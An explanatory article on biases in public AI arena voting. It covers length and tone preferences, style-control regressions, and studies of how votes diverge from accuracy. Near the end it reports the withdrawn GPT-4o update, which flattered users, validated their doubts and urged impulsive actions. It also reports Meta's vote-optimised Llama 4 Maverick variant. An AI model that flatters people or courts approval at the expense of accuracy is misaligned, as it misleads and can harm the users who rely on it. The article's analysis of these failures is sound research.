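# Length, politeness and unknown expertise: biases in crowd voting on AI answers

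## What a vote in a model arena records

A model arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site pools the votes into a leaderboard. Journalists treat changes at the top as news. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly item on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, went through the new entrants for the week to 22 November place by place, and cautioned that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences and is not a test of absolute ability.

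There are two main reasons to interpret arena votes with caution. Voters may prefer a longer or more polite answer to a more accurate one. Also, anyone can vote anonymously, so the site cannot tell which voters know the subject.

The largest of these sites is Arena, which began in April 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company. It was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 10 million visitors a month in June 2026 and over 82 million votes to date. That total includes votes for its image and video rankings as well as the rest of the platform. On 22 November 2026, the text ranking alone drew on 9,241,799 votes across 427 models (Arena, 2026). The company makes its money by selling evaluations, and its customers include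 AI developers whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported annualised revenue of 100 million dollars.

The French state runs a smaller arena, Compar:IA, backed jointly by the Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate, DINUM. It opened in October 2024 to collect prompts and preferences in French, which are scarce in public data. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026. Schools and universities use the arena widely, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to access it during 2026 through a national digital-skills programme. Its crowd is therefore probably rather different from Arena's.

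### One battle, step by step

Arenas call a single comparison a battle. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Arena's founders, describes a procedure that has changed little since. A visitor writes a prompt on any topic, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side. The visitor can vote at once or keep talking to both models until one seems better. There are four possible votes: A, B, "tie" and "both are bad". The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote.

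In the data from Arena's first nine months, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so at least seven votes in ten must have followed a single exchange. Voters do not give a reason for their choice or say whether they checked anything. Each vote's record consists of a prompt, two answers, two model names and one of four outcomes.

Hiding the models' names keeps visitors from favouring an answer because it came from a famous laboratory. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the rankings. In the early data, Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name.

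The voters are anonymous too. Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and they used IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, to look for suspicious voting. Compar:IA requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers. Termignon and colleagues accept that this limits what they know about each vote, but defend it because it makes it easier for non-experts to take part. A crowd voter under these conditions is a self-selected visitor whose knowledge of the subject is not recorded. A site could still ask voters what they know while keeping the models' names hidden.

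### From votes to scores

Arena first used Elo ratings, the chess system that adjusts a player's score after every game. Elo gives recent games more weight than old ones, and the blogger realcwl points out that processing the same votes in reverse order produces a quite different ranking. LMSYS, the research group then running the site, announced in its December 2023 post *Chatbot Arena* that it was moving to the Bradley–Terry model, which calculates all the scores from all the votes at once and gives more stable results. Compar:IA's leaderboard also uses Bradley–Terry.

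The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model one number, R, and turns the gap between two numbers into a probability of winning. On the 400-point scale borrowed from chess it reads:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If model A has a score of 1,500 and model B has 1,400, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.56. One divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the battles that produce a winner. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%. Only the gap matters, so adding 1,000 to every score leaves the predicted win rates the same. The software searches for the scores that would make the actual votes most probable.

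The gaps at the top of the table are small. On 22 November 2026, the first fifteen text models were within 34 points of one another, so the leader would be expected to beat the fifteenth about 55% of the time. Its 7-point lead over the runner-up gave it an expected win rate of 51% against that model. Arena therefore now prints a "rank spread" beside each model, showing the best and worst places it could hold given the statistical uncertainty.

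The formula has a term for each model but none for the voter. A cardiologist's vote on a question about heart drugs moves the scores as much as a vote from someone who is guessing. Chiang and colleagues did weight the votes, but only to correct for how often the site showed each pair of models. Arena has since added terms for length and formatting, an adjustment known as style control, but these describe the answers, not the people judging them.

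### Four things a vote might measure

A vote for answer B could mean that the visitor liked reading it or found it useful for her task. It could also reflect the answer's overall quality, as a careful and knowledgeable judge would assess it, or its accuracy, meaning whether what it states is correct.

Accuracy and usefulness often go together, since a false answer is seldom much use. But an answer that makes no definite claims contains no errors and helps nobody, and a charming answer can be wrong. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs", which suggests judging by usefulness. Even a voter who follows that instruction usually has to judge before she has run the code or cooked the recipe, so at best her vote records how useful she expects the answer to be.

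"Bias" here means a systematic departure of votes from a stated target. The word has no clear meaning without a target, because the same voting habit can be a bias relative to one target but not another.

Suppose a visitor asks whether 91 is a prime number. Answer A says no, because 91 is 7 times 13. Answer B says the same and adds three paragraphs on how to test any number by dividing it by the primes up to its square root. The visitor votes for B. Both answers are correct, so the battle is a draw on accuracy. If the longer answer wins seven in ten battles of this kind, the votes depart systematically from accuracy, and the length preference (the tendency of the longer answer to win, whatever the cause) is a bias relative to that target. But the visitors who chose B may have been pupils who wanted to learn the method. In that case B served them better, and the same votes show no bias relative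 to usefulness. If they only wanted a yes or a no, and picked B because it looked thorough, the votes are biased relative to usefulness too.

If answer B also said, wrongly, that the next prime after 91 is 93 (it is 97; 93 is 3 times 31), answer A would be the more accurate of the two. A pupil who does not check might still vote for B and leave satisfied but misinformed. The recorded vote would be the same as in the other versions of this example.

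### The case for crowd voting

Arenas became popular because the alternatives have serious faults. The usual way to test a model is to give it a fixed set of questions with known answers. Chiang and colleagues object that such questions are rarely open-ended, that they can leak into training data, and that many complex tasks have no answer key. Arena's visitors ask new questions of their own, and in the early data they did so in more than 100 languages. A request for help with a letter of condolence has no correct answer, so a preference is probably the best evidence available. The pairwise format also helps, because people who disagree about what deserves seven out of ten can still say which of two answers they prefer.

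With 10,000 votes, the margin of error on a win rate is about one percentage point, so stray clicks and passing moods largely cancel out, but a bias that voters share does not. If a preference for long answers raised a model's win rate against equal opponents from 50% to 53%, its score would rise by about 21 points, and more votes from the same sort of people would not bring it back down. On the November table, 20 points separated first place from fifth.

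Another argument is that satisfaction is the right thing to measure. In conference slides on the project, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". People use chatbots for their own purposes, and no expert can judge better than a parent whether a bedtime story pleased a child. Arena says that good evaluation should reflect lived experience and "not just expert opinion", and Angelopoulos compares voting on the site to democracy. The comparison works well for liking and reasonably well for usefulness, but it fails for accuracy, because a majority vote cannot determine whether 93 is prime. Publishing a leaderboard of satisfaction is legitimate as long as readers do not take it for a leaderboard of correctness.

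Arena has partly come to this view itself. In July 2026 it wrote that checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may not reflect factual correctness. It introduced an optional ranking in which software extracts the checkable claims from a sample of answers and search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. By default, this factual score counts for 25% of the ranking and votes count for 75%. Across roughly 130,000 text battles, models' factual scores had only a weak positive correlation with their scores from votes. This suggests that votes may not reflect factual correctness well, but the checking is automatic and covers only what can be verified on the web. Some divergence is also expected because an answer with no checkable claims can avoid any factual penalty.

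Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line. These rankings don't use pairwise votes and began with five signals instead. Two come from the agent's working environment and track recovery from command errors and attempts to call tools that do not exist. The other three still depend on whether users mark a task as done, whether they praise or complain, and whether they accept a correction.

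A model's rank in coding can differ greatly from its rank in the text votes. On 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) by 107 points but ranked eighth in the text votes. Coding and everyday chat are different tasks, so this difference does not show that either ranking is wrong. In *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, Souissi (2026) noticed a similar split that month in OpenAI's models, which did better on standardised tests than in human preference.

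### Two claims to test

Doubts about crowd voting rest on two claims. The first is that an answer's presentation (its length, formatting and tone) can win it the vote even when it is the less accurate answer. The second is that an arena without information about its voters cannot sort their votes by expertise, meaning the knowledge needed to tell whether the answers to a particular prompt are correct.

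Either claim could be true without the other. Experts might be just as susceptible to a well-laid-out answer as anyone else, so knowing who they were would help very little. Anonymity would also do little harm if crowds and experts voted alike, and Chiang and colleagues did find good agreement between them in an early check.

To show that presentation itself influences votes, researchers have to hold the content fixed while changing the presentation, or check the accuracy of both answers independently of the vote. A finding that long or friendly answers tend to win is not enough, because such answers may contain more of what the voter was looking for.

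## The preference for longer answers

The preference for longer answers could have several causes. Voters may want a complete answer, one that covers what the question calls for. They may take padding, which could be deleted without losing anything, as a sign of effort. They may also like formatting such as headings and bullet points, which adds some length and makes an answer easier to scan.

Real answers are hard to sort this way. The three extra paragraphs on testing for primes were padding for a pupil who wanted only to know whether 91 is prime, but useful to one who wanted the method.

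A recipe can divide readers in the same way. A sponge cake recipe with no oven temperature is too short, and a cook should vote against it. A 200-word opening on the history of sponge cake is padding for almost anyone who wants to bake. But an experienced baker knows what "cream the butter and sugar" means, while a beginner needs two more sentences explaining it.

A longer proof is sometimes also more accurate, so a preference for length and a preference for accuracy can produce the same vote. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational takes about four lines, one of which goes from "p² is even" to "p is even" without comment. A mathematician will probably prefer it that way, and a student may want the missing line. But if a proof skips a step that is actually in doubt, it fails as a proof, and a longer version that supplies the step is more accurate.

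### Adding length to the regression

Arena introduced style control in August 2024 and explained the method in a blog post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*

The starting point is the ordinary Bradley–Terry calculation, written as a logistic regression, a standard way of predicting an outcome with two possible values. Each battle becomes a row of data with +1 in the column of the left-hand model, −1 in the column of the right-hand model and 0 everywhere else, plus the result. The regression finds a strength β for each model so that the following equation fits the votes as well as possible:

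ln(odds that A beats B) = β_A − β_B

Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 60% win rate means odds of 1.5. This is the earlier formula written with natural logarithms instead of powers of ten. Multiplying a β by about 174 converts it to points on Arena's scale.

Style control adds a term for length:

ln(odds that A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γz

Here z describes how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ describes how closely the votes follow that difference. The regression estimates γ from the same votes and at the same time as the β values. To get z, LMSYS starts with the difference in length divided by the sum of the lengths:

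(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

The length term is based on the difference between the two answers' lengths, divided by their sum. Length is measured in tokens, the words and fragments of words that models process. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20/1,020, or about 0.02. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or about 0.33, although the gap is again 20 tokens. Dividing by the sum reflects how much more readers notice 20 extra tokens in a very short answer than in a long one. The last step rescales the result so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a typical difference for the battles in the data. When the two answers are equally long, the length term is zero or very nearly zero, and β_A − β_B alone predicts the result.

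The first version also included counts of headers, list items and bold passages in markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for formatting. Each count has its own z and γ. According to the appendix on style control in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the purpose is to answer the question "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?"

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of battles, a lead of about 70 points, and A's answers are always one standard deviation longer. If the length coefficient γ is 0.238, length accounts for 0.238 of the total log-odds of 0.405. The remaining 0.167 is equivalent to a win rate of 54% and a lead of 29 points. The value of γ has to come from other battles in which the lengths vary, because A's strength and wordiness always appear together in its battles with B.

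### Where the method came from

LMSYS adapted the idea from AlpacaEval, a test in which a version of GPT-4, rather than human voters, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easily length could change the result. When they told the baseline model, also a version of GPT-4, to answer with as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, the rate fell to 22.9%.

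Their correction is a regression with three terms: one for the model, one for the difference in length and one for the difficulty of the instruction. After fitting it, they set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate. With this adjustment, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same prompts. Unlike Arena's, the length term uses the absolute difference in length, so it would treat answers of 20 and 40 tokens the same as answers of 500 and 520, and it flattens out as the difference grows.

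Dubois and colleagues also anticipated the opposite trick, in which a developer cuts off its model's answers to questions the model handles badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to the answers' shortness and raise the model's score to compensate. They limited the size of the length term to make this harder.

Adjusting AlpacaEval for length raised the correlation between its ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena did not adjust for length at the time, so the improvement suggests that AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge favoured long answers more strongly than Arena's voters did.

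### Arena's results in 2024 and 2025

In the August 2024 analysis, length had by far the largest coefficient, and LMSYS described the markdown features as second-order. LMArena next published coefficients in April 2025, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which is mainly about tone. The length coefficient had hardly changed.

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 | An even contest becomes (April 2025) |
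|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.2381 | 55.9% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.0290 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.0201 | 50.5% |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.0135 | 50.3% |

The last column converts each coefficient into a win rate for an answer that has one standard deviation more of the feature than its rival. The conversion depends on the coefficients' units. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies Arena's method to its own arena's votes and gives the equation, in which the style terms are in natural log-odds and the differences are standardised. One standard deviation of extra length therefore multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.2381, or about 1.27, which turns an even contest into roughly 56 to 44. On Arena's scale that is about 41 points, more than the 34 points that separated the top fifteen text models in November 2026.

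The length difference that counts as one standard deviation depends on how widely lengths vary in the data. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, a 650-token answer would be one standard deviation longer than a 350-token answer.

The adjustment left the top two models in the 2024 ranking in place but moved several others. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model whose high position had puzzled many users, fell from a tie for sixth to 11th. Grok-2-mini, from Elon Musk's company xAI, fell from sixth to 18th. Two of Anthropic's models rose: Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to tenth. LMSYS also named Llama 3.1 405B among the models that gained, although it stayed sixth overall and moved only from fourth to third on difficult prompts.

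Length accounted for only part of this. Claude 3 Opus rose to 14th when LMSYS adjusted for length alone, but to eighth when it adjusted for markdown alone. GPT-4o-mini also fell further under the markdown adjustment than under the length adjustment. This is compatible with small markdown coefficients, because a coefficient describes the effect of a typical difference, and a model that formats its answers very unusually can still gain or lose a lot.

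Length and formatting also overlap. Leaving length out of the regression raised the coefficient for lists from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with many list items tend to be long. Leaving out markdown raised the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267. Most of the apparent preference for lists could therefore have been a preference for longer answers, while there is much less evidence that the apparent preference for length was a preference for formatting.

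In July 2025 the site released about 140,000 text battles from the preceding three months, with token and markdown counts for each. The accompanying post, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, reported that the style coefficients had been fairly stable over time, which is consistent with the small change between the two sets in the table. Answers could still have grown longer over that time. The length coefficient is based on the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so if every model had doubled its output, the coefficient would not have changed.

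### Other voters and other judges

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, runs a similar ranking inside its own chat application, where only verified users can vote. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers that were 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of comparisons, and answers that were 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The figures don't add up to 100% because some comparisons ended in ties. A gap of 2,000 tokens is very large, roughly 1,500 English words. Nearly nine in ten of these users had a college degree, so the preference for long answers is not confined to people with little education. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

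*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), which differs more from Arena, compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions per language on health, finance and local culture. The judges were paid workers recruited through Karya, a data company that focuses on rural and marginalised communities, and most had never seen a chatbot's answers before. They worked on smartphones, did not know which model had written which answer, and recorded a spoken reason for each choice. Three workers judged each of 21,690 battles, and GPT-4 judged the same battles separately.

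Both the human judges and GPT-4 preferred longer answers, and the preference grew with the difference in length before weakening above 100 words. For differences of 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer answer about 60% of the time, and the human judges did so slightly more often. Watts and colleagues suspected that the preference weakened because very long answers in these languages more often contained gibberish. They also read through some of the answers and noticed that people liked explanations with examples, which take more words. Their percentages are simple win rates that don't account for which model wrote each answer, so part of the preference may come from better models writing longer answers.

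Humans in this study favoured longer answers slightly more than the AI judge did, but this does not hold for AI judges in general. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 percentage points more than human annotators did, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about two points less. When the humans called a tie and an AI judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The human preference for length also varied by language and was strongest in Hindi, where annotators judged the longer answer more relevant in 85.6% of cases.

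Some arenas report little or no preference for longer answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing, the longer answer won in only 51.05% of comparisons. Annotators had detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. That may have reduced the preference, but the workers in *PARIKSHA* also had to give reasons and still tended to prefer longer answers. A simpler explanation is that role-playing answers are short, so voters had little difference in length to react to. The median difference was 3 tokens.

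*SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, reports a length coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 for Chatbot Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena, where models can search the web. *SciArena* presents the lower figure as a sign of more reliable votes. But it first rewrites all answers into a standard format. If this makes their lengths more alike, one standard deviation is a smaller difference in length, so the coefficient would shrink even if voters liked long answers just as much.

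### Length as a carrier of information

Long answers may win because they contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested this by splitting the quality a judge sees in an answer into two parts. The first, desirability, is the probability that the judge will find the answer acceptable. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and by definition does not depend on length. The second, information mass, is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They assume that perceived quality rises with the sum of the two.

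Information mass is measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is once the question is known. Repeating a paragraph adds length but almost no entropy, because the second copy is predictable from the first.

Hu and colleagues ran experiments that changed one part while trying to keep the other steady. In one, they pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, which tripled the length, left the information unchanged and pushed the win rate below the 50% expected of the original. In another, they asked for lengthy answers full of broad, unrelated detail, with about as much information as the original, and these also lost more often than they won. Asking for thorough coverage of every relevant aspect raised both information mass and win rate, while concise answers scored lower on both. They conclude that length affects the verdict mainly through the information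 an answer carries.

If human voters behave in the same way, much of the length preference is a preference for completeness, and crude padding should not win votes. But GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers in these experiments. An AI judge processes every word of a text pasted three times, while a person comparing two long answers may skim both. In one example from the paper, about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 voted for the longer answer and people voted for the shorter one. One example is weak evidence, but it is a reason to test the result on crowd voters before assuming it applies to them.

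The split has its own weakness, which is that false details add information mass as readily as true ones. Entropy measures how surprising a text is, not whether it is true, and an invented date is as unpredictable as a real one. Errors are supposed to lower desirability, but they can only do so if the judge notices them. The definition also assumes that length never makes an answer less acceptable, which may not hold for a reader who wanted one line.

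### Association and cause

Arena's regression shows that longer answers won more often than the strengths of the two models would predict. Its coefficient does not establish how much a developer would gain by making answers longer, because something that accompanies length may have been the reason for the wins. LMSYS acknowledged this in 2024, calling its analysis observational. It gave step-by-step answers to reasoning questions as an example of a possible confounder, since showing the steps makes an answer longer and can also make it better.

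In an invented example, two equally strong models each show their working in a random half of their answers, which doubles the length of those answers. Voters like to see the working but don't care about length. When only one answer shows working, it wins 60% of the time. Otherwise, each answer is equally likely to win. The longer answer therefore wins 60% of the battles in which the lengths differ, and the regression gives length a clearly positive coefficient. But a developer who concluded that length itself wins votes, and padded every answer to double its length, would gain nothing.

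The coefficient will instead understate voters' preference for longer answers if many of the longest ones are garbled, as Watts and colleagues suspected in their data.

The β terms do help separate the effect of length from that of model quality. If a model is both better and wordier than its rivals on every kind of question, its strength score can account for the extra wins. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies the method to Compar:IA's votes, also accounts for stable differences between models this way. The adjustment can make a large difference. In the arena that Huang and colleagues built, visitors compared chatbots that ten AI agents had trained from the same starting model. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in the first round. Once the regression included the models' strengths and their formatting, the length coefficient was 0.169, equivalent to a win rate of about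 54% for a one-standard-deviation step in length, and its margin of error included zero. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the first counts any difference in length, but much of the raw advantage evidently went along with better models or heavier formatting. In the second round the coefficient was 0.394, clearly above zero.

Liu (2026), in a blog post, found a similar pattern with a different method in the 140,000 battles that LMArena released. In a regression that did not account for each model's strength, word count was the best predictor of a win among eleven features of the text, with a coefficient of 0.58. The coefficient fell to 0.14 when he included only battles between models whose overall win rates were within five points of each other.

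The β terms cannot capture variation from one question to the next. A model that is strong on heart drugs and weak on tax law will probably write more about heart drugs and deserve more votes there. Its strength score is an average over both subjects, so the regression may attribute wins to length when they came from expertise. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, one chatbot's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508 after a second round of training. Even with length and formatting in the regression, its gap to the reference model shrank from 207 points to 35. Either the longer answers were also better, or a single length term could not fully account for such a large change.

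Users in Scale AI's report also preferred answers that took longer to load. Few people enjoy waiting, and Scale AI suggests that users may associate the delay with more careful thought, or that some factor missing from the regression explains both the delay and the preference. This coefficient is therefore a poor reason for a developer to slow its model down. The length coefficient comes from the same kind of regression and calls for the same caution.

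LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown. The hard part of a trial of length would be lengthening an answer without adding anything a reader could use.

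## The preference for polite and warm answers

Tone is harder to study than length because it covers several different qualities. Politeness means following conventions of courtesy, such as thanking the user or softening a correction. Warmth means showing friendliness or concern for the user, and enthusiasm means showing excitement. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

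Suppose a pupil tells a chatbot that 91 is a prime number. A curt answer might be "No, 7 × 13". A polite one might begin "I'm afraid it isn't" and explain that 91 is 7 times 13. A warm one might add that this number catches a lot of people out, and an enthusiastic one might say that the pupil has picked a great example. All four are accurate, but a sycophantic answer would say that she is right. Voting for the polite answer over the curt one does not reward an error, whereas voting for the sycophantic one does.

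Most of the evidence from arenas concerns positive tone, a mixture of warmth and enthusiasm. Much less of it concerns politeness itself, and the best experiments on sycophancy took place outside arenas.

### Arena's analysis of tone

For its April 2025 post on tone, LMArena had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and give the chatbot's side one of five labels. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "positive" meant friendly and supportive, "neutral" meant calm and factual, "negative" meant slightly dismissive or mildly critical, and "very negative" meant angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive. LMArena instructed the model to ignore what the user had written.

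This scale does not measure politeness separately. A courteous, businesslike answer would probably count as neutral. An answer that politely pointed out a flaw in the user's reasoning might count as negative, because the definition of negative includes mild criticism.

LMArena added the five labels and a count of emojis to the style control regression. It then ran the regression again without length and markdown.

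| Feature | Coefficient | Coefficient without length and markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |

Cheerful answers did somewhat better than expected from the models' strengths, while flat or mildly critical answers did worse. Emojis made almost no difference. Most of the tone coefficients were larger when LMArena did not control for length and markdown, so part of the apparent preference for a positive tone probably came from cheerful answers being longer or more heavily formatted.

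The tone coefficients are far smaller than the length coefficient, which is more than eight times the one for "very positive" and more than five times the size of the one for "negative". In an otherwise even contest, the "very positive" coefficient of 0.0285 raises an answer's chance of winning to 50.7%, while the length coefficient raises it to 55.9%.

But this comparison may exaggerate the difference. If LMArena standardised the labels as it did length, each coefficient gives the effect of a change of one standard deviation, and a rare label has a small standard deviation. Suppose exactly one of the two answers is very positive in 9% of battles. The standard deviation is then 0.3, so gaining the label is a change of 3.3 standard deviations, which would raise an answer's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 52.4%. That is worth about 17 points on Arena's scale, still less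 than the 41 points for a typical difference in length.

LMArena also published the raw win rates for each pair of tones. Each figure below is the percentage of battles that the tone on the left won against the tone at the top.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
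| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |

Without adjusting for length or for which model wrote each answer, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which looks like a much stronger preference than the coefficients imply. Tone can also depend on how well the model has done, since a model that has solved the problem can present the solution cheerfully, while one that cannot help is more likely to apologise or refuse. LMArena acknowledged that positive tone might go along with better answers.

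Very negative answers are an exception to the general pattern, since they beat negative answers 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. LMArena attributes this to some users asking for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and voting for the model that complies. The classifier ignored the user's messages, so it gave requested and unprompted insults the same label. These figures may also be based on few battles. The published win rate of very negative against positive answers is 0.402597, which matches 31 wins in 77 battles.

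When LMArena adjusted the ranking for length, formatting and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. Tone may account for only a small part of these changes, because the adjustment covered all three features at once.

### Politeness on its own

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured politeness separately from friendliness, enthusiasm and agreement with the user. They took 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena from June to August 2024 and had an AI model decide which answer in each pair showed more of each of 40 traits. They then compared the results with the votes.

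Their measure, strength, multiplies how far the votes agree with the trait beyond chance by the share of battles in which the trait distinguishes the two answers. If one answer was noticeably politer in half of all battles and won 60% of those, politeness would have a strength of 0.10.

The traits that voters favoured most were structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), giving more examples (0.10) and confidence (0.10). Neither politeness nor any other form of friendliness was in the top five. The least favoured traits included conciseness (−0.09), an avoidant tone (−0.07), admitting uncertainty (−0.05) and refusing to answer (−0.05). Voters therefore seem to have cared more about whether an answer was definite than whether it was polite.

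The result was different for PRISM, a collection of about 8,000 conversations that focus on controversial and value-laden topics. People there preferred politer and less casual language, perhaps because courtesy matters more when the subject is sensitive.

Politeness is difficult to label, though. When two of the researchers checked 101 comparisons by hand, their agreement on whether the two answers differed in politeness was barely better than chance. When both saw a difference, they always agreed on which answer was politer. A weak result for politeness could therefore be partly due to poor measurement.

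An older and much smaller study asked people directly what they liked. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They found errors in 52% of its answers and judged 77% of them verbose. The model was the 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so these figures are no guide to the accuracy of current models.

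The researchers then showed 12 programmers, 11 of them students, pairs of answers to eight of the questions. One answer in each pair came from ChatGPT and the other was the accepted human answer from Stack Overflow. The participants could search the web and run the code, but could not consult Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and they failed to recognise incorrect answers as incorrect 39% of the time.

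In interviews afterwards, six of the 12 participants said language style had influenced their preferences. Four of them liked ChatGPT's polite and well-structured language, and two preferred the casual style of the human answers. Ten participants named correctness as the main factor.

Kabir and colleagues also report that 77% of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were wrong. This is weak evidence that participants value a pleasant manner over accuracy. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they picked would have been wrong even if they had chosen at random. With only 56 pairs of ratings, roughly 20 of them in ChatGPT's favour, the difference between 63% and 77% could easily be chance.

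Participants correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so their opinion of ChatGPT could have affected their choices. The researchers also did not vary politeness, so the interviews show that some people liked it but not that it changed their choices.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, on 5 April 2025. In its announcement, quoted by a reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version it had released. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the experimental version reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arena then added the released model to the leaderboard, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama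 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

In a response reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said that Meta had interpreted Arena's policy in a way it did not expect from model providers. Arena updated the policy and published more than 2,000 of the model's battles.

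Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied in The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described this one as a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". In Meta's defence, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that this one had "Experimental" in its name. But Meta had not said that the results did not apply to the downloadable model.

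Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions by giving the released model the prompts from the published battles and having an AI model judge which version's answer showed more of each trait. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the arena version scored 0.97 for being more verbose, 0.96 for using more bold and italics, and 0.95 for being more enthusiastic. It also engaged more actively with the user and used less formal language.

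The episode is good evidence that a developer can tune a model for arena votes and reach a much higher rank than its public model does, but weak evidence about tone in particular, because length, formatting and enthusiasm all changed together. Arena's coefficients suggest that length had a larger effect. A fall of 30 places is also a crude measure because, as The Decoder pointed out, models' scores often differ only marginally.

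### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Later the same month, OpenAI had trouble with feedback from its own users. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

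Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version while others keep the old one. The measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage patterns and preferences between two answers shown side by side. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests also generally looked good.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model before launch, said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI says the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It went ahead with the launch because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

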